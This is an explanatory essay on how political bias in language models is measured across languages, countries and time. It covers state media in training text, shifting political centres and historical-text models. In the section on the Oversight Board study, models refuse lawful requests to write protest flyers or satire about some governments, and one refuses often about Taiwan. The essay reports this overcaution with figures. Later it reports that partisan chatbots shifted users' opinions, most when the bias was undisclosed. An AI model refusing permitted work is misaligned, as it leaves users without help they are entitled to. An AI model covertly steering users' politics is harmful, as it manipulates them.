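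- English, with the same instruction about nationality

Switching the language and naming a nationality both changed the answers, but naming a nationality brought them closer to that country's survey results than switching the language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in English. Whatever the prompt, the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

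The same paper explains that earlier results on language alone conflict. Cao and colleagues (2023) found that an older version of ChatGPT generally matched a country better when prompted in that country's language, while Durmus and colleagues (2024) found no consistent improvement in Russian, Turkish or Chinese. The newer paper covers more models and two surveys, so its negative result carries more weight, though its models date from 2025 or earlier.

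Naming a nationality in the prompt failed for some countries in Tao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4, and a model told to reply as an Iranian may produce a stereotype of Iranians. In practice, a chatbot user who mentions living in Tehran is asking for an answer that fits Iran's laws and disputes, which doesn't require the model to pretend to be Iranian. These experiments tested models told to answer as someone of a given nationality, so they are only indirect evidence about what models do when they learn where a user lives.

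### A question about abortion law, in Spanish

Using language to stand for a country fails most obviously when many countries share a language. *Bias Beyond Borders* lists Spanish for six countries (Spain, Mexico, Colombia, Argentina, Peru and Venezuela) and Arabic for another six. It also lists four languages for Pakistan and six for South Africa. Vicario and colleagues' method has the same limitation because a model that receives one Spanish questionnaire gives one set of answers, whichever Spanish-speaking public the researchers compare them with.

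Suppose someone asks a chatbot in Spanish whether abortion is legal and whether it should be, and gives no location. Argentina has allowed abortion on request up to 14 weeks since a law passed in December 2020. Colombia has allowed it up to 24 weeks since a 2022 court ruling. El Salvador bans it in all circumstances, and in Mexico the rules depend partly on the state. No single answer is correct for all Spanish speakers, and a wrong guess about the country could lead a woman in El Salvador to admit to something the police treat as a crime.

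The chatbot could assume the user lives in the most likely country. Mexico has more Spanish speakers than any other country, but only about a quarter of the world's native speakers live there. If users are spread in the same way, this guess would be wrong about three times out of four.

Dialect only partly narrows down a user's country. A user who writes *vos* for "you" is probably not from Spain or most of Mexico, but *vos* is common in both Argentina and El Salvador, which have nearly opposite abortion laws.

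The user's internet address or account settings would usually identify the country, but they fail for travellers and for people who hide their location, as someone asking about an illegal abortion has good reason to do. Such a user may also be alarmed to find that the chatbot has her location. And she may care about the politics of a different place from the one whose laws apply to her. A Salvadoran living in Texas is subject to Texas law, which bans nearly all abortions, but she may be asking because of a debate at home, and a Colombian in Madrid can still vote in Colombian elections.

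The best reply is probably a short one that says the law varies widely between Spanish-speaking countries, gives two or three examples with dates, and asks which country the user means. The user has to send one more message, but that is worthwhile for the legal half of the question because the model can then look up a definite answer.

How to answer the other half, whether abortion should be legal, also depends on the country, even if the model takes no side. In Argentina, the main political argument is whether to keep abortion on request. In El Salvador, campaigners have fought for exceptions after rape or when the woman's life is in danger. A reply that balances a total ban against those exceptions would describe the Salvadoran dispute reasonably well but leave out abortion on request, which Argentine law already allows. An average across all Spanish speakers has the same weakness as a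 world median, because they do not vote on abortion together. Until the user names a country, the model can set out the main moral arguments on each side, which are much the same everywhere, without suggesting where the middle lies.

An evaluator could test this with six prompts, asking the question in Spanish with no location, with Argentina named, and with El Salvador named, then repeating all three in English. When the prompt names El Salvador, the model should describe the law the same way in both languages. If the descriptions differ, the model has made an error in at least one language, and the evaluator can tell this without knowing where El Salvador's political centre is.

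## How state-controlled media shapes answers in some languages

Lim and Röttger found that GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, both American models, wrote more favourably on China issues in Chinese than in English. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues propose that such differences arise because governments that control the media shape much of the text online, and models trained on that text reproduce its slant, most strongly in the language of the text. The paper tests this with five studies of China and one of 37 other countries. China's rules for AI providers are an unlikely cause of Lim and Röttger's result, because those rules apply only to services in China.

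### Government scripts in the training text

The researchers needed text they could attribute to the state, so they used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call this material state-coordinated media.

They then searched for its wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. They compared the five-word sequences in pairs of documents, with a similarity of 0.2 as the threshold for a match. Two documents with 100 different sequences each reach this threshold if they share 20. Two assistants read a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

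About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched text from state-controlled media, 41 times the number of documents that come from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword, while for documents about football or the weather it stayed near the overall rate. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who removed all those sites would still keep most of the copied text.

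Commercial developers do not publish their training text, so the second study looked for traces of it in the models. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially distinctive of state-coordinated media and gave models the first ten words of each. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that their training text included state-coordinated media, but it does not show what share of the text came from there, because the researchers chose the phrases a model would be most likely to memorise.

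### Training a model on the scripts

The third study tests cause and effect. The researchers trained separate versions of Llama 2, an open model with very little Chinese in its original training, each on one set of Chinese documents. The sets were scripted news, other news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and general web text. Every version then got the same further training in English so that it could answer questions. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a model that had not been trained on the Chinese documents.

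If the extra documents had made no difference, each version would have given the more favourable answer about half the time. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles, the smallest amount tested, did so almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but less so. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country, while the version trained on the same number of general web documents still answered that it is an autocracy.

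The versions differed only in their extra documents, so those documents must have caused the difference in the answers. The scripts also had a stronger effect than the other state-controlled news, so their effect cannot be explained just by adding Chinese news on the same subjects.

The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, but not how much more favourable it was. The experiment may also overstate the effect in a commercial model. The scripts came at the end of Llama's pretraining, when new text probably has more influence, whereas a commercial developer would mix them with far more text of other kinds. The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese.

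### The same question in Chinese and English

In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing the language of the question. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was 52.8%, which is no different from guessing.

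With language models as judges, the share for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

The fifth study used real questions that mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, with 822 from WildChat (a collection of ChatGPT conversations) and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again answered more favourably in Chinese. The researchers also found that half of the political requests from WildChat's Chinese users were for text such as school essays or work documents, whose readers may not know that a model wrote them.

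In both studies, the language of the question changed the answer, but neither shows which feature of the Chinese training text was responsible. Chinese writers might describe China more warmly than English-speaking writers do, even without a government script. Patriotism alone would not explain the results for Russia and North Korea, but ordinary Chinese writers may also be friendlier to those countries. The Llama experiment shows that scripts can cause such a difference, but nobody has measured how much of the difference in commercial models comes from scripts.

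### Thirty-seven language-exclusive countries

If media control is the cause, the same pattern should appear in other countries whose governments control the press. The sixth study covers 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkey, Poland and Denmark, where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the official language live. One national media system therefore probably produces much of the text in each language. The researchers gave four models about 134 prompts per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders.

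The less free a country's press, the more answers in its national language favoured its government compared with answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable. Waight and colleagues connect this with research showing that competition between news outlets can increase demand for negative stories. So text from a free press is not automatically neutral either.

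This study is correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from Denmark in many other ways, and models may handle some of their languages badly. A model that is weak in Turkmen might write blander and more positive answers about everything. The researchers checked for this by asking about the United States and China in each language, and the trend did not appear. They also used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison, and the results mostly held. Neither check rules out that people in some of these countries sincerely write more favourably about their governments.

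The choice of countries also limits the result. It excludes the Arab countries, for example, because they share a language, so a model's Arabic answers could reflect the media of several governments at once.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only part of the state's influence on Chinese text, and that nobody can compare a commercial model with an identical one trained without state media. They concede that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best explains the six together. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the direct causal evidence comes from small open models.

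### The replication on current models

The researchers ran these tests between late 2023 and early 2025. They have since repeated three of the studies on newer models and published the results on a companion website. Co-author Solomon Messing reports on his own site that the less free a country's press is, the more pro-government the answers in its national language tend to be, relative to those in English. The correlation is −0.89, which means that a straight line accounts for about 79% of the variation between countries. Messing counts 38 countries, probably because the website plots China alongside the original 37.

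Unlike the *Nature* paper, the replication has not been peer reviewed, and its methods differ. According to the website's *Cross-National Audit*, the team excluded questions that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the paper kept them. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If DeepSeek refuses mainly the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers show little about how it handles those questions. A panel of six models judged most of the answers, which makes the results less dependent on any one judge, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 had only one judge. The close correlation also does not rule out the other explanations for the pattern.

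The newer models completed state-coordinated phrases much more often than the older ones. The website's *Memorization Evidence* notes that larger models generally memorise more, so the increase need not mean that developers now use more of this material.

Messing also compared nine current models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English, and its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss this kind of slant, because a model that is equally favourable in both would show no difference. The model's answers may reflect DeepSeek's own choices and China's legal requirements as well as its training text.

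### Democratic and authoritarian leaders

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025) compared models' opinions of different governments. They asked eight models 39 survey-style questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether the model approves of the leader's handling of the economy. They scored the answers from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable) and used an academic classification to sort the countries into democracies and autocracies.

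In English, all eight models rated democratic leaders higher than authoritarian ones, by 0.17 on average. In Mandarin the average gap was 0.11, and it narrowed for six models. Every model rated authoritarian leaders more favourably in Mandarin than in English, but six also rated democratic leaders more favourably. Part of the change was therefore a more positive tone towards leaders in general. Claude and Grok refused so often that their scores are less reliable.

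Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) appears to report the opposite. The article is based on *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust and which makes binding decisions about content on Meta's platforms. In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from six companies, including Meta, on five jurisdictions that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The headline's "Western" is a poor description of the second group, which includes Japan and Taiwan.

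The Board asked the models in English to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions. They refused 34% of requests about the restrictive group and 14% of those about the permissive one. The models differed widely. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% for the restrictive group and 16% for the permissive one. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for flyers against Xi Jinping, once adding that it could not do this for "any other political leader". It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

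These findings do not conflict, because the studies compared different things:

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues | One government, in two languages | Which answer is more favourable | The national language is more favourable where the press is less free |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Democratic and authoritarian leaders, in English and Mandarin | Approval of the leader | Democratic leaders score higher, usually by less in Mandarin |
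| Oversight Board | Ten jurisdictions, in English | Refusal to write criticism | More refusals where the law punishes criticism |

A model can have a lower opinion of Xi than of King Charles and still refuse to write a flyer against Xi, because its opinion (position) is separate from its willingness to help (treatment). The Oversight Board also asked the models for opinions, and they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, which fits the approval scores.

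They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments, but this looks more like caution than approval. The reasoning behind 57% of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the permissive group. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons don't reliably explain why it gave an answer.

The Board could not determine what caused the refusals. Chinese state media is an unlikely cause, since the requests were in English and the refusals extended to Thailand and Saudi Arabia. Safety fine-tuning is more plausible, because a flyer can put a protester in danger. But Claude Sonnet 4 also refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Taiwan does not punish such criticism, so local law cannot fully explain the refusals. The model may have treated any subject related to the dispute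 with China as sensitive.

### Censorship and the national centre

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked models to name a role model for each of 222 nationalities. For countries under authoritarian rule, 67.2% of the political figures named were authoritarian. A government that decides which figures schools and newspapers may praise also influences which names a model finds in its training data, so a developer who wanted a model to reflect each country's own views could mistake the government's influence for those views.

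State control of the media raises a serious objection to using a national spectrum as the reference point. Suppose a country's people are evenly divided over their president and write 50 favourable texts and 50 critical ones. Censors delete 40 of the critical texts, and the government publishes 60 favourable articles. A model trained on the resulting 110 favourable texts and 10 critical ones learns from data in which 92% of the texts support the president, even though only half the people do.

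An evaluator who estimated the national centre from the same text would miss the problem. If the government moves the centre of that text from 5 to 7 and the model moves with it, the measured lean is still zero.

Party records have the same weakness where the state decides who may stand for election, and fear can distort surveys. If 60% of people support the government and half of the rest pretend to, a survey will show 80% support.

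Researchers can estimate the size of this effect with a list experiment. They give one random group three harmless statements and a second group the same three plus "I support the government". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, the difference of 0.6 implies that about 60% support the government, and no individual has had to say whether they do.

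Since the direct survey reported 80%, fear would have added about 20 points in this example. The gap could be much larger or smaller elsewhere, so an evaluator would have to run the experiment in each country rather than apply one correction everywhere.

A survey can in principle identify the median voter's opinions in a censored country, but even perfectly honest answers would reflect the government's influence, because people form opinions from the news they are allowed to read. A model's agreement with those opinions is therefore weak evidence that it treats the government impartially.

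### Replacing the national centre

The Oversight Board proposes international human rights law as the standard. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information. The UN committee that interprets the covenant considers laws against criticising the authorities incompatible with it. The Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. It also notes that social media companies can block a post in the country whose law forbids it and leave it visible elsewhere.

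In *An Export We Don't Want*, the Board calls the speech norms of repressive governments "illegitimate". A Thai royalist could reply that many Thais revere their king, and that foreign experts have no right to decide how people may speak about him. This objection is weaker where the government has accepted the standard, as Thailand, Cambodia and Turkey have by becoming parties to the covenant. China has signed but not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has not signed, so the standard does come from outside for those two.

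The royalist's argument also doesn't justify refusing a user in Brisbane who wants a flyer for a lawful protest there. Refusing would itself apply a foreign standard to an Australian. A user in Bangkok faces real danger, because insulting the king can bring up to 15 years in prison, but a clear warning would let that user decide whether to take the risk.

A developer can learn from human rights law that users should be able to criticise a government, but not where the centre of opinion lies on taxes or farm subsidies. Independent surveys can help locate that centre, and they are less open to the charge of foreign interference because they record the views of a country's own people. They work best where respondents can answer anonymously and the government does not control the fieldwork. In the most closed countries, where neither condition holds, an evaluator should report that the centre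 is unknown.

Comparing languages takes fewer resources and can cover many countries at once, but it also imposes an outside standard if the English answers are treated as correct. English text reflects the interests of American and British media, among others, so a developer who made every Vietnamese answer match the English one would be imposing American and British ideas of the political centre on Vietnamese speakers. Waight and colleagues add that a company could remove the difference between languages by translating questions internally, but this would only hide the influence of powerful institutions.

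A difference between a model's answers in two languages is a good reason to check the evidence. If the model calls an election fair in one language and rigged in another, observers' reports and the published counts can help show which is right. Using this evidence doesn't mean judging the election by another country's political centre. The objection to outside standards is much stronger when the question is whether the winner's policies are good.

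## How the centre moves over time

A government can move its country's political centre by controlling the press, but the centre also moves in countries with a free press. The share of Americans who thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% by 2023. Anthropic states that its even-handedness test does not anticipate such changes in political debate, and any test that measures a model against one year's politics has the same limitation.

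Public opinion, party positions and the range of views that people take seriously can all change, and they do not always change together. An evaluator therefore has to decide which one the reference point should follow.

### The Overton window

The Overton window is the range of policies that a public regards as acceptable to propose. Joseph Overton, an executive at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s. Lehman (2009), then the Center's president, explains that Overton took one area of policy and arranged the options from less free to more free, meaning from more government intervention to less. He drew this scale vertically to avoid confusion with left and right. For education, the federal government runs every school at one end, and government has no involvement at the other. The window is the group of neighbouring options somewhere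 in between, the only ones politicians can safely support. It can move up or down, widen or shrink.

Lehman considers it rare for politicians to move the Overton window. In his account, society changes first, and politicians then adopt what has become acceptable. The Mackinac Center gives Prohibition as an example. The United States banned alcohol nationally in 1920, but almost no American politician would propose doing so today. According to another Mackinac Center article, Lehman's examples of ideas that were once treated as jokes and later became law include same-sex marriage and Michigan's right-to-work law, which stopped employers from requiring workers to pay union fees. Michigan has since repealed the right-to-work law, so a policy can also lose the support that made it possible.

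The Mackinac Center openly uses the Overton window to promote its own policies, and the theory doesn't include a way to measure where the window's edges are. An evaluator has to infer them from bills, party platforms and election campaigns. The idea is still useful because a model that presents several sides of a question needs a range of views, and a median is only a single point. In the United States in 1925, a balanced answer about alcohol would have included the case for a national ban. Today it could reasonably leave that out unless the user asked about it.

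### One answer at three dates

Gallup has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples as valid, with the same rights as traditional marriages. Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026) contains the full series. Suppose a model always answers yes:

| Date | Public: yes | Public: no | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | 27% | 68% | In the minority by 41 points |
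| December 2011 | 48% | 48% | Level |
| May 2026 | 65% | 32% | In the majority by 33 points |

The answer was to the left of the median voter in 1996 and matches the median voter's answer now, although the model never changed.

The long trend is far too large to be an artefact of the survey, but the smaller movements are less certain. Gallup used to ask about marriages "between homosexuals". In 2006 it tested this wording against a newer one on separate halves of its sample. Support was 39% with the old wording and 42% with the new. The preceding questions may matter more. In May 2004, 42% supported same-sex marriage when the question followed others about gay rights and relations, compared with between 32% and 36% in four other polls that year without those questions.

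US support for same-sex marriage has fallen by six points since 2023, mostly because Republicans have changed their minds. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support among Republicans has dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37% now, while support among Democrats is unchanged at 87%. In 2022, a model that said it supported same-sex marriage agreed with most people in both parties. The same answer still agrees with the median voter, but it is now a partisan position on the US left-right axis.

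The range of acceptable proposals has moved differently from public opinion. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*, report that legislators in at least 11 US states recently introduced measures calling for a ban on same-sex marriage. Most made little progress, but Idaho's House passed a resolution asking the Supreme Court to reverse its 2015 decision legalising same-sex marriage nationwide. The 32% who now oppose same-sex marriage are a minority about as large as the 27% who supported it in 1996. Yet in 1996 the Senate voted 85–14 to deny such marriages federal recognition, and few national politicians argued for them. Today's minority has more influence because it includes most supporters of a party that governs many states. An evaluator therefore cannot use national percentages alone to work out which proposals are acceptable.

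In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party dropped its earlier definition of marriage as between one man and one woman, even though support for same-sex marriage was falling among Republican voters.

### Opinion on refugees in Sweden and Britain

Opinion on immigration has been less steady than support for same-sex marriage, which rose for a quarter of a century before it slipped. The SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg has asked Swedes since 1990 whether accepting fewer refugees is a good proposal. In 1990, 61% said it was. Demker (2025) shows in *Attityder till flyktingmottagande och religionsfrihet* that this share fell during the 1990s, rose again early in the new century and reached its lowest point, 40%, in 2015, when about 163,000 people applied for asylum in Sweden. Opposition then rose sharply, reaching 56% in 2024, and the latest figure, for 2025, is 53% (SOM Institute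 2026). Comparing only 1990 with 2025 would show a modest fall in opposition but hide the swing in between.

Policy did not simply follow voters' opinions. Demker (2024) describes several measures to reduce immigration to Sweden in the 1990s, when voters' opposition to accepting refugees was declining.

The views that count as left-wing or right-wing also changed. Demker examined how many Swedes fully agree that immigrants should be free to practise their religion. In 1999, the gap between left-wing and right-wing respondents was seven points or less in every age group, and in two groups the right was slightly more supportive. By 2024, the left was between 19 and 31 points more supportive. The 1999 figures for the oldest group come from very few people, and the institute changed the answer options in 2011, but these problems can't explain all of the growth in the gap. Support rose on the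 left and hardly changed on the right. If a model had fully agreed with the statement in 1999, its answer would have been almost no evidence of its politics, but the same answer now looks left-wing.

Sweden's centre has moved closer to the right-wing parties on nuclear power but closer to the left on private health care. The share of Swedes who want to abolish nuclear power fell from 75% in 1986 to 32% in 2025, while support for more private health care fell from 45% when the institute first asked to 15% in 2025.

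British attitudes to immigration also softened and then hardened. *UK Public Opinion toward Immigration* (Richards, Fernández-Reino and Blinder, 2025) reports that concern had started to rise again by 2023, when 52% wanted lower immigration. Ipsos' *Net migration likely to fall close to pre-Brexit levels* describes attitudes as more negative than they had been for some time, though not quite as negative as before the 2016 referendum. Number Cruncher's *British Future Immigration Attitudes Tracker* (2026) found that 55% wanted a reduction and that 49% wrongly believed net migration had risen the previous year, when it had fallen sharply. A model could use these polls as good evidence of what people want when updating its reference point to match British opinion, but it should still correct the false belief about net migration.

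### Measuring how parties move

Surveys can repeat a question for decades. Parties do not answer the same questions every year, so political scientists infer their movements from other records. Each method has to assume that something stays constant:

| Method | Evidence | What must stay comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Roll-call scaling | Votes by legislators | The positions of members who serve for many years |
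| Manifesto Project | Election programmes | The political meaning of each category |
| Expert surveys | Ratings by political scientists | How experts use the scale |

DW-NOMINATE, the best-known roll-call method, was developed by the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal. It places members of the US Congress on a scale from about −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), so that members who often vote together are close to each other. Members who serve in several Congresses connect one period with the next, on the assumption that each of them stays in one place or moves in a straight line over a career. If a long-serving senator votes more conservatively than the newcomers who replaced her colleagues, the method places the newcomers to her left. But if most long-serving members abruptly moved right together, the scores could wrongly show part of that movement as newcomers arriving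 on the left.

Votes are also an imperfect measure of legislators' views. When a left-wing Democrat votes with the Republicans against her party's bill because she finds it too weak, the method moves her score towards theirs. The topics of votes change too, so the same score in 1975 and 2025 doesn't mean support for the same policies.

A 2022 Pew Research Center analysis of these scores found that between the early 1970s and the early 2020s the average House Democrat moved from −0.31 to −0.38 and the average House Republican from 0.25 to 0.51. The midpoint between the parties therefore moved from −0.03 to about +0.07. An evaluator who used that midpoint as the centre of American politics would have moved the reference point to the right, regardless of how voters' opinions changed.

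Researchers at the Manifesto Project divide each party's programme into short statements and sort them into categories such as welfare expansion or law and order. The project's standard index subtracts the percentage of statements in left-wing categories from the percentage in right-wing ones. If 30% of a programme falls into right-wing categories and 20% into left-wing ones, the party scores +10. The index counts support for protecting domestic industry as left-wing, so the 2024 Republican platform's call for tariffs on foreign goods pushed the party's score to the left. The index also measures how much space a party gives to a subject, so a party can change its score just by writing more about crime. These problems also affect Kim and Fording's estimates of the median voter, which depend on manifesto scores.

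Expert surveys can take account of a party's reputation and recent behaviour, but experts may judge a party against its current rivals. If every party in a country moved one point to the right, experts who graded them against one another would give the same scores as before. Researchers can check for this by asking each new panel to rate the same invented party, but they cannot add that party to surveys already completed.

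All of these methods measure the distance between parties at one time better than they measure how far a whole party system has moved. A finding that a party has moved is more convincing when two of the methods support it, because they depend on different assumptions.

### When specialists changed a classification

Expert consensus also changes. In December 1973, the board of the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove homosexuality from its manual of mental disorders. A year earlier, a model that followed the association's official view would have described gay people as mentally ill.

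The case for no longer classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder was partly empirical. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published the results of personality tests on 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men. Experts who did not know which men were gay could not tell the two groups apart. The rest of the case was about how to define a disorder. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the change, argued that a disorder must regularly cause distress or impair a person's functioning. Personality tests cannot establish that definition, because it depends partly on what counts as harm.

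Opponents forced a vote of the whole membership in 1974, and 58% of those voting supported the board. Critics have objected ever since that doctors should not settle science by ballot, and that gay activists had pressured the association by disrupting its meetings. Defenders reply that the old classification had relied heavily on patients who sought treatment and on moral disapproval of homosexuality. The vote shows how many psychiatrists accepted the change, but the evidence on whether they were right is in studies such as Hooker's.

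The change came at different times in different countries. China's psychiatrists removed homosexuality as a disorder in itself from their manual in 2001, 27 years after American psychiatrists did. Public opinion in the United States also lagged behind the specialists. In 2001, 40% of Americans told Gallup that homosexual behaviour was morally acceptable.

Updating a factual reference point is easier to justify than updating one based on opinion, because later specialists can use both the old evidence and the new. But a model should explain whether specialists changed their view because of new findings, a new definition or both. An evaluator should also record the date of the consensus. Otherwise, an accurate answer from an old model could look like a political mistake.

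### Whether newer models have moved left

Models change too, usually faster than electorates do. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, borrowed the Overton window to describe what models will say. They asked 27 models from eight providers to write a short essay on each of the Political Compass Test's 62 statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated how strongly each essay agreed with its statement. On a sample of 248 essays, its ratings matched those of the two researchers 90.3% of the time when reduced to two positions.

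To find the limits of each model's range, the researchers repeated the test with eight extreme personas, such as a left-wing authoritarian. The resulting positions covered from 0.3% of the compass for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most models rarely expressed authoritarian views, or views that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal, even when prompted to.

This range differs from Overton's window, which covers what politicians can support without losing votes. A model may fail to express a view because of its safety training or because it plays roles badly. Llama 2 covered 1.7% of the compass and Llama 4 covered 50.6%, but the newer model may be either more willing to present different views or better at following instructions.

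Azzopardi and Moshfeghi also report that later models from most providers default to positions further to the left and more socially liberal. The economic scores in their results, where negative numbers are left-wing, give the claim only partial support:

| Developer | Early model | Intermediate model | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2: −2.0 | Llama 3: −4.6 | Llama 4: −6.4 |
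| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: −3.0 | GPT-4o: −0.4 | GPT-5 mini: −6.2 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro: −6.6 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: −1.9 | Gemini 2.0 Flash: −5.1 |

Meta's models moved steadily left. OpenAI's moved towards the centre and then far to the left, while Google's latest model was less left-wing than its first. The paper gives Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identical scores on both axes, which may be a copying error. Barmettler's Swiss comparison of older and newer models found that as many moved right as left, so a general move to the left remains unproven.

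On an unchanged questionnaire, Llama 4 scored 4.4 points to the left of Llama 2. This difference does not depend on where the centre is, because the centre cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, as it does when comparing two languages. But the difference may not reflect a change in political outlook. Weak models sometimes give inconsistent answers that average out near zero, so a more capable model can score further from zero just by being more consistent.

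The questionnaire cannot show whether the newer model is further from the public. One of the compass's statements supports letting same-sex couples adopt children. If the site still scores it as it did in 2001, agreement moves a model the same distance towards the libertarian end, even though the view has become much more common. To measure lean at both dates, researchers would need the public's responses to the statements at both dates.

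If models moved to the left between 2023 and 2025, changes in American opinion probably don't explain it, at least on same-sex marriage, because support for it fell slightly in those years. That is only one issue, and the study covers too few models from each developer to distinguish a trend from ordinary differences between products.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

Most language models learn from the modern web, so it is hard to tell how much their values depend on the period of the text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained instead on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1931. The text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

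Talkie was the only model outside the self-expression half of The Economist's values map. According to the article, as quoted by Why Evolution Is True, Talkie answered that God is extremely important and that it is "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". Its answers also favoured law and order more strongly than those of any leading model the magazine tested. These answers plausibly result from training on old text, and they suggest that language models do not inevitably have the secular and liberal values of current models.

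Talkie is still a poor substitute for a survey from 1930. Its training text comes from people who could get their work published, so factory workers and domestic servants had little influence on it. Its answers therefore can't show where the median voter stood.

The model is not purely historical either. Some later text got past the filters, so Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Its makers fine-tuned it partly on etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, but also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its replies and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits. These influences would probably make its values more modern, so they are unlikely to explain its religious and traditional answers.

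The Economist compared Talkie with models that differ from it in size and training method as well as in the age of their text. Talkie's makers have also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists this twin for controlled comparisons. Giving both models the same fine-tuning and then the same values questions would better test how much the period of the text matters.

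### Party positions after the training cutoff

Every model has a training cutoff, a date after which it has little or no training text, and parties can change their positions after that date. Sweden's Social Democrats opposed joining NATO for decades, then reversed their position in May 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. Public support for membership, which the SOM Institute had measured at 15% in 1994, reached 64% in 2022. A model with a cutoff in January 2022 and no access to newer information would misstate the position of Sweden's largest party and misplace the country's centre on NATO.

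In their study of the 2025 German and Dutch elections, Peters and colleagues warn that models' knowledge of party positions can go out of date, though they did not measure how errors grow with time. In one test, they removed the passage that explained a party's position. GPT-5.4 declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash usually noted that the evidence was missing, but sometimes answered from memory anyway. In the German test, 93% of Claude's answers from memory and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. The researchers think these figures are high because both models' training cutoffs were close to the election, so the models could do much worse on the same test a few years later.

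New parties are also difficult because models are trained on little text about them. When the researchers added a passage that contradicted the position of one of the newer parties, Germany's BSW or the Dutch BBB, the models usually blended the two positions instead of pointing out the conflict.

Supplying current documents appears to solve much of the problem. In another test, Peters and colleagues replaced a party's explanation with one from a party at the opposite end of the spectrum. Overall scores stayed within one percentage point of the normal test, which suggests that models will report a new position even when it contradicts what they learned in training. However, the models softened the party's language more often in this test.

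A web search can supply a party's latest position on NATO. It may be less effective at correcting a model's estimate of which opinions are ordinary and which are extreme, because no single document contains that information. An evaluator could test this by asking models to choose the main opposing views on an issue where opinion changed after their training cutoff.

### Models that move public opinion

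A model may also influence the opinions used to judge it. In an experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, Americans discussed political questions with chatbots that the researchers had made partisan. The Economist, as quoted by Why Evolution Is True, reports that Democrats who used a Republican-leaning model became much more likely to take Republican positions, and Republicans who used a Democratic-leaning one moved towards Democratic ones. The effect was stronger when nobody had told participants about the bias.

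Suppose a model stays at 4 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) while the median voter starts at 5. If the median moves 5% of the remaining distance towards the model each year, the lean after t years is:

lean = −1 × 0.95ᵗ

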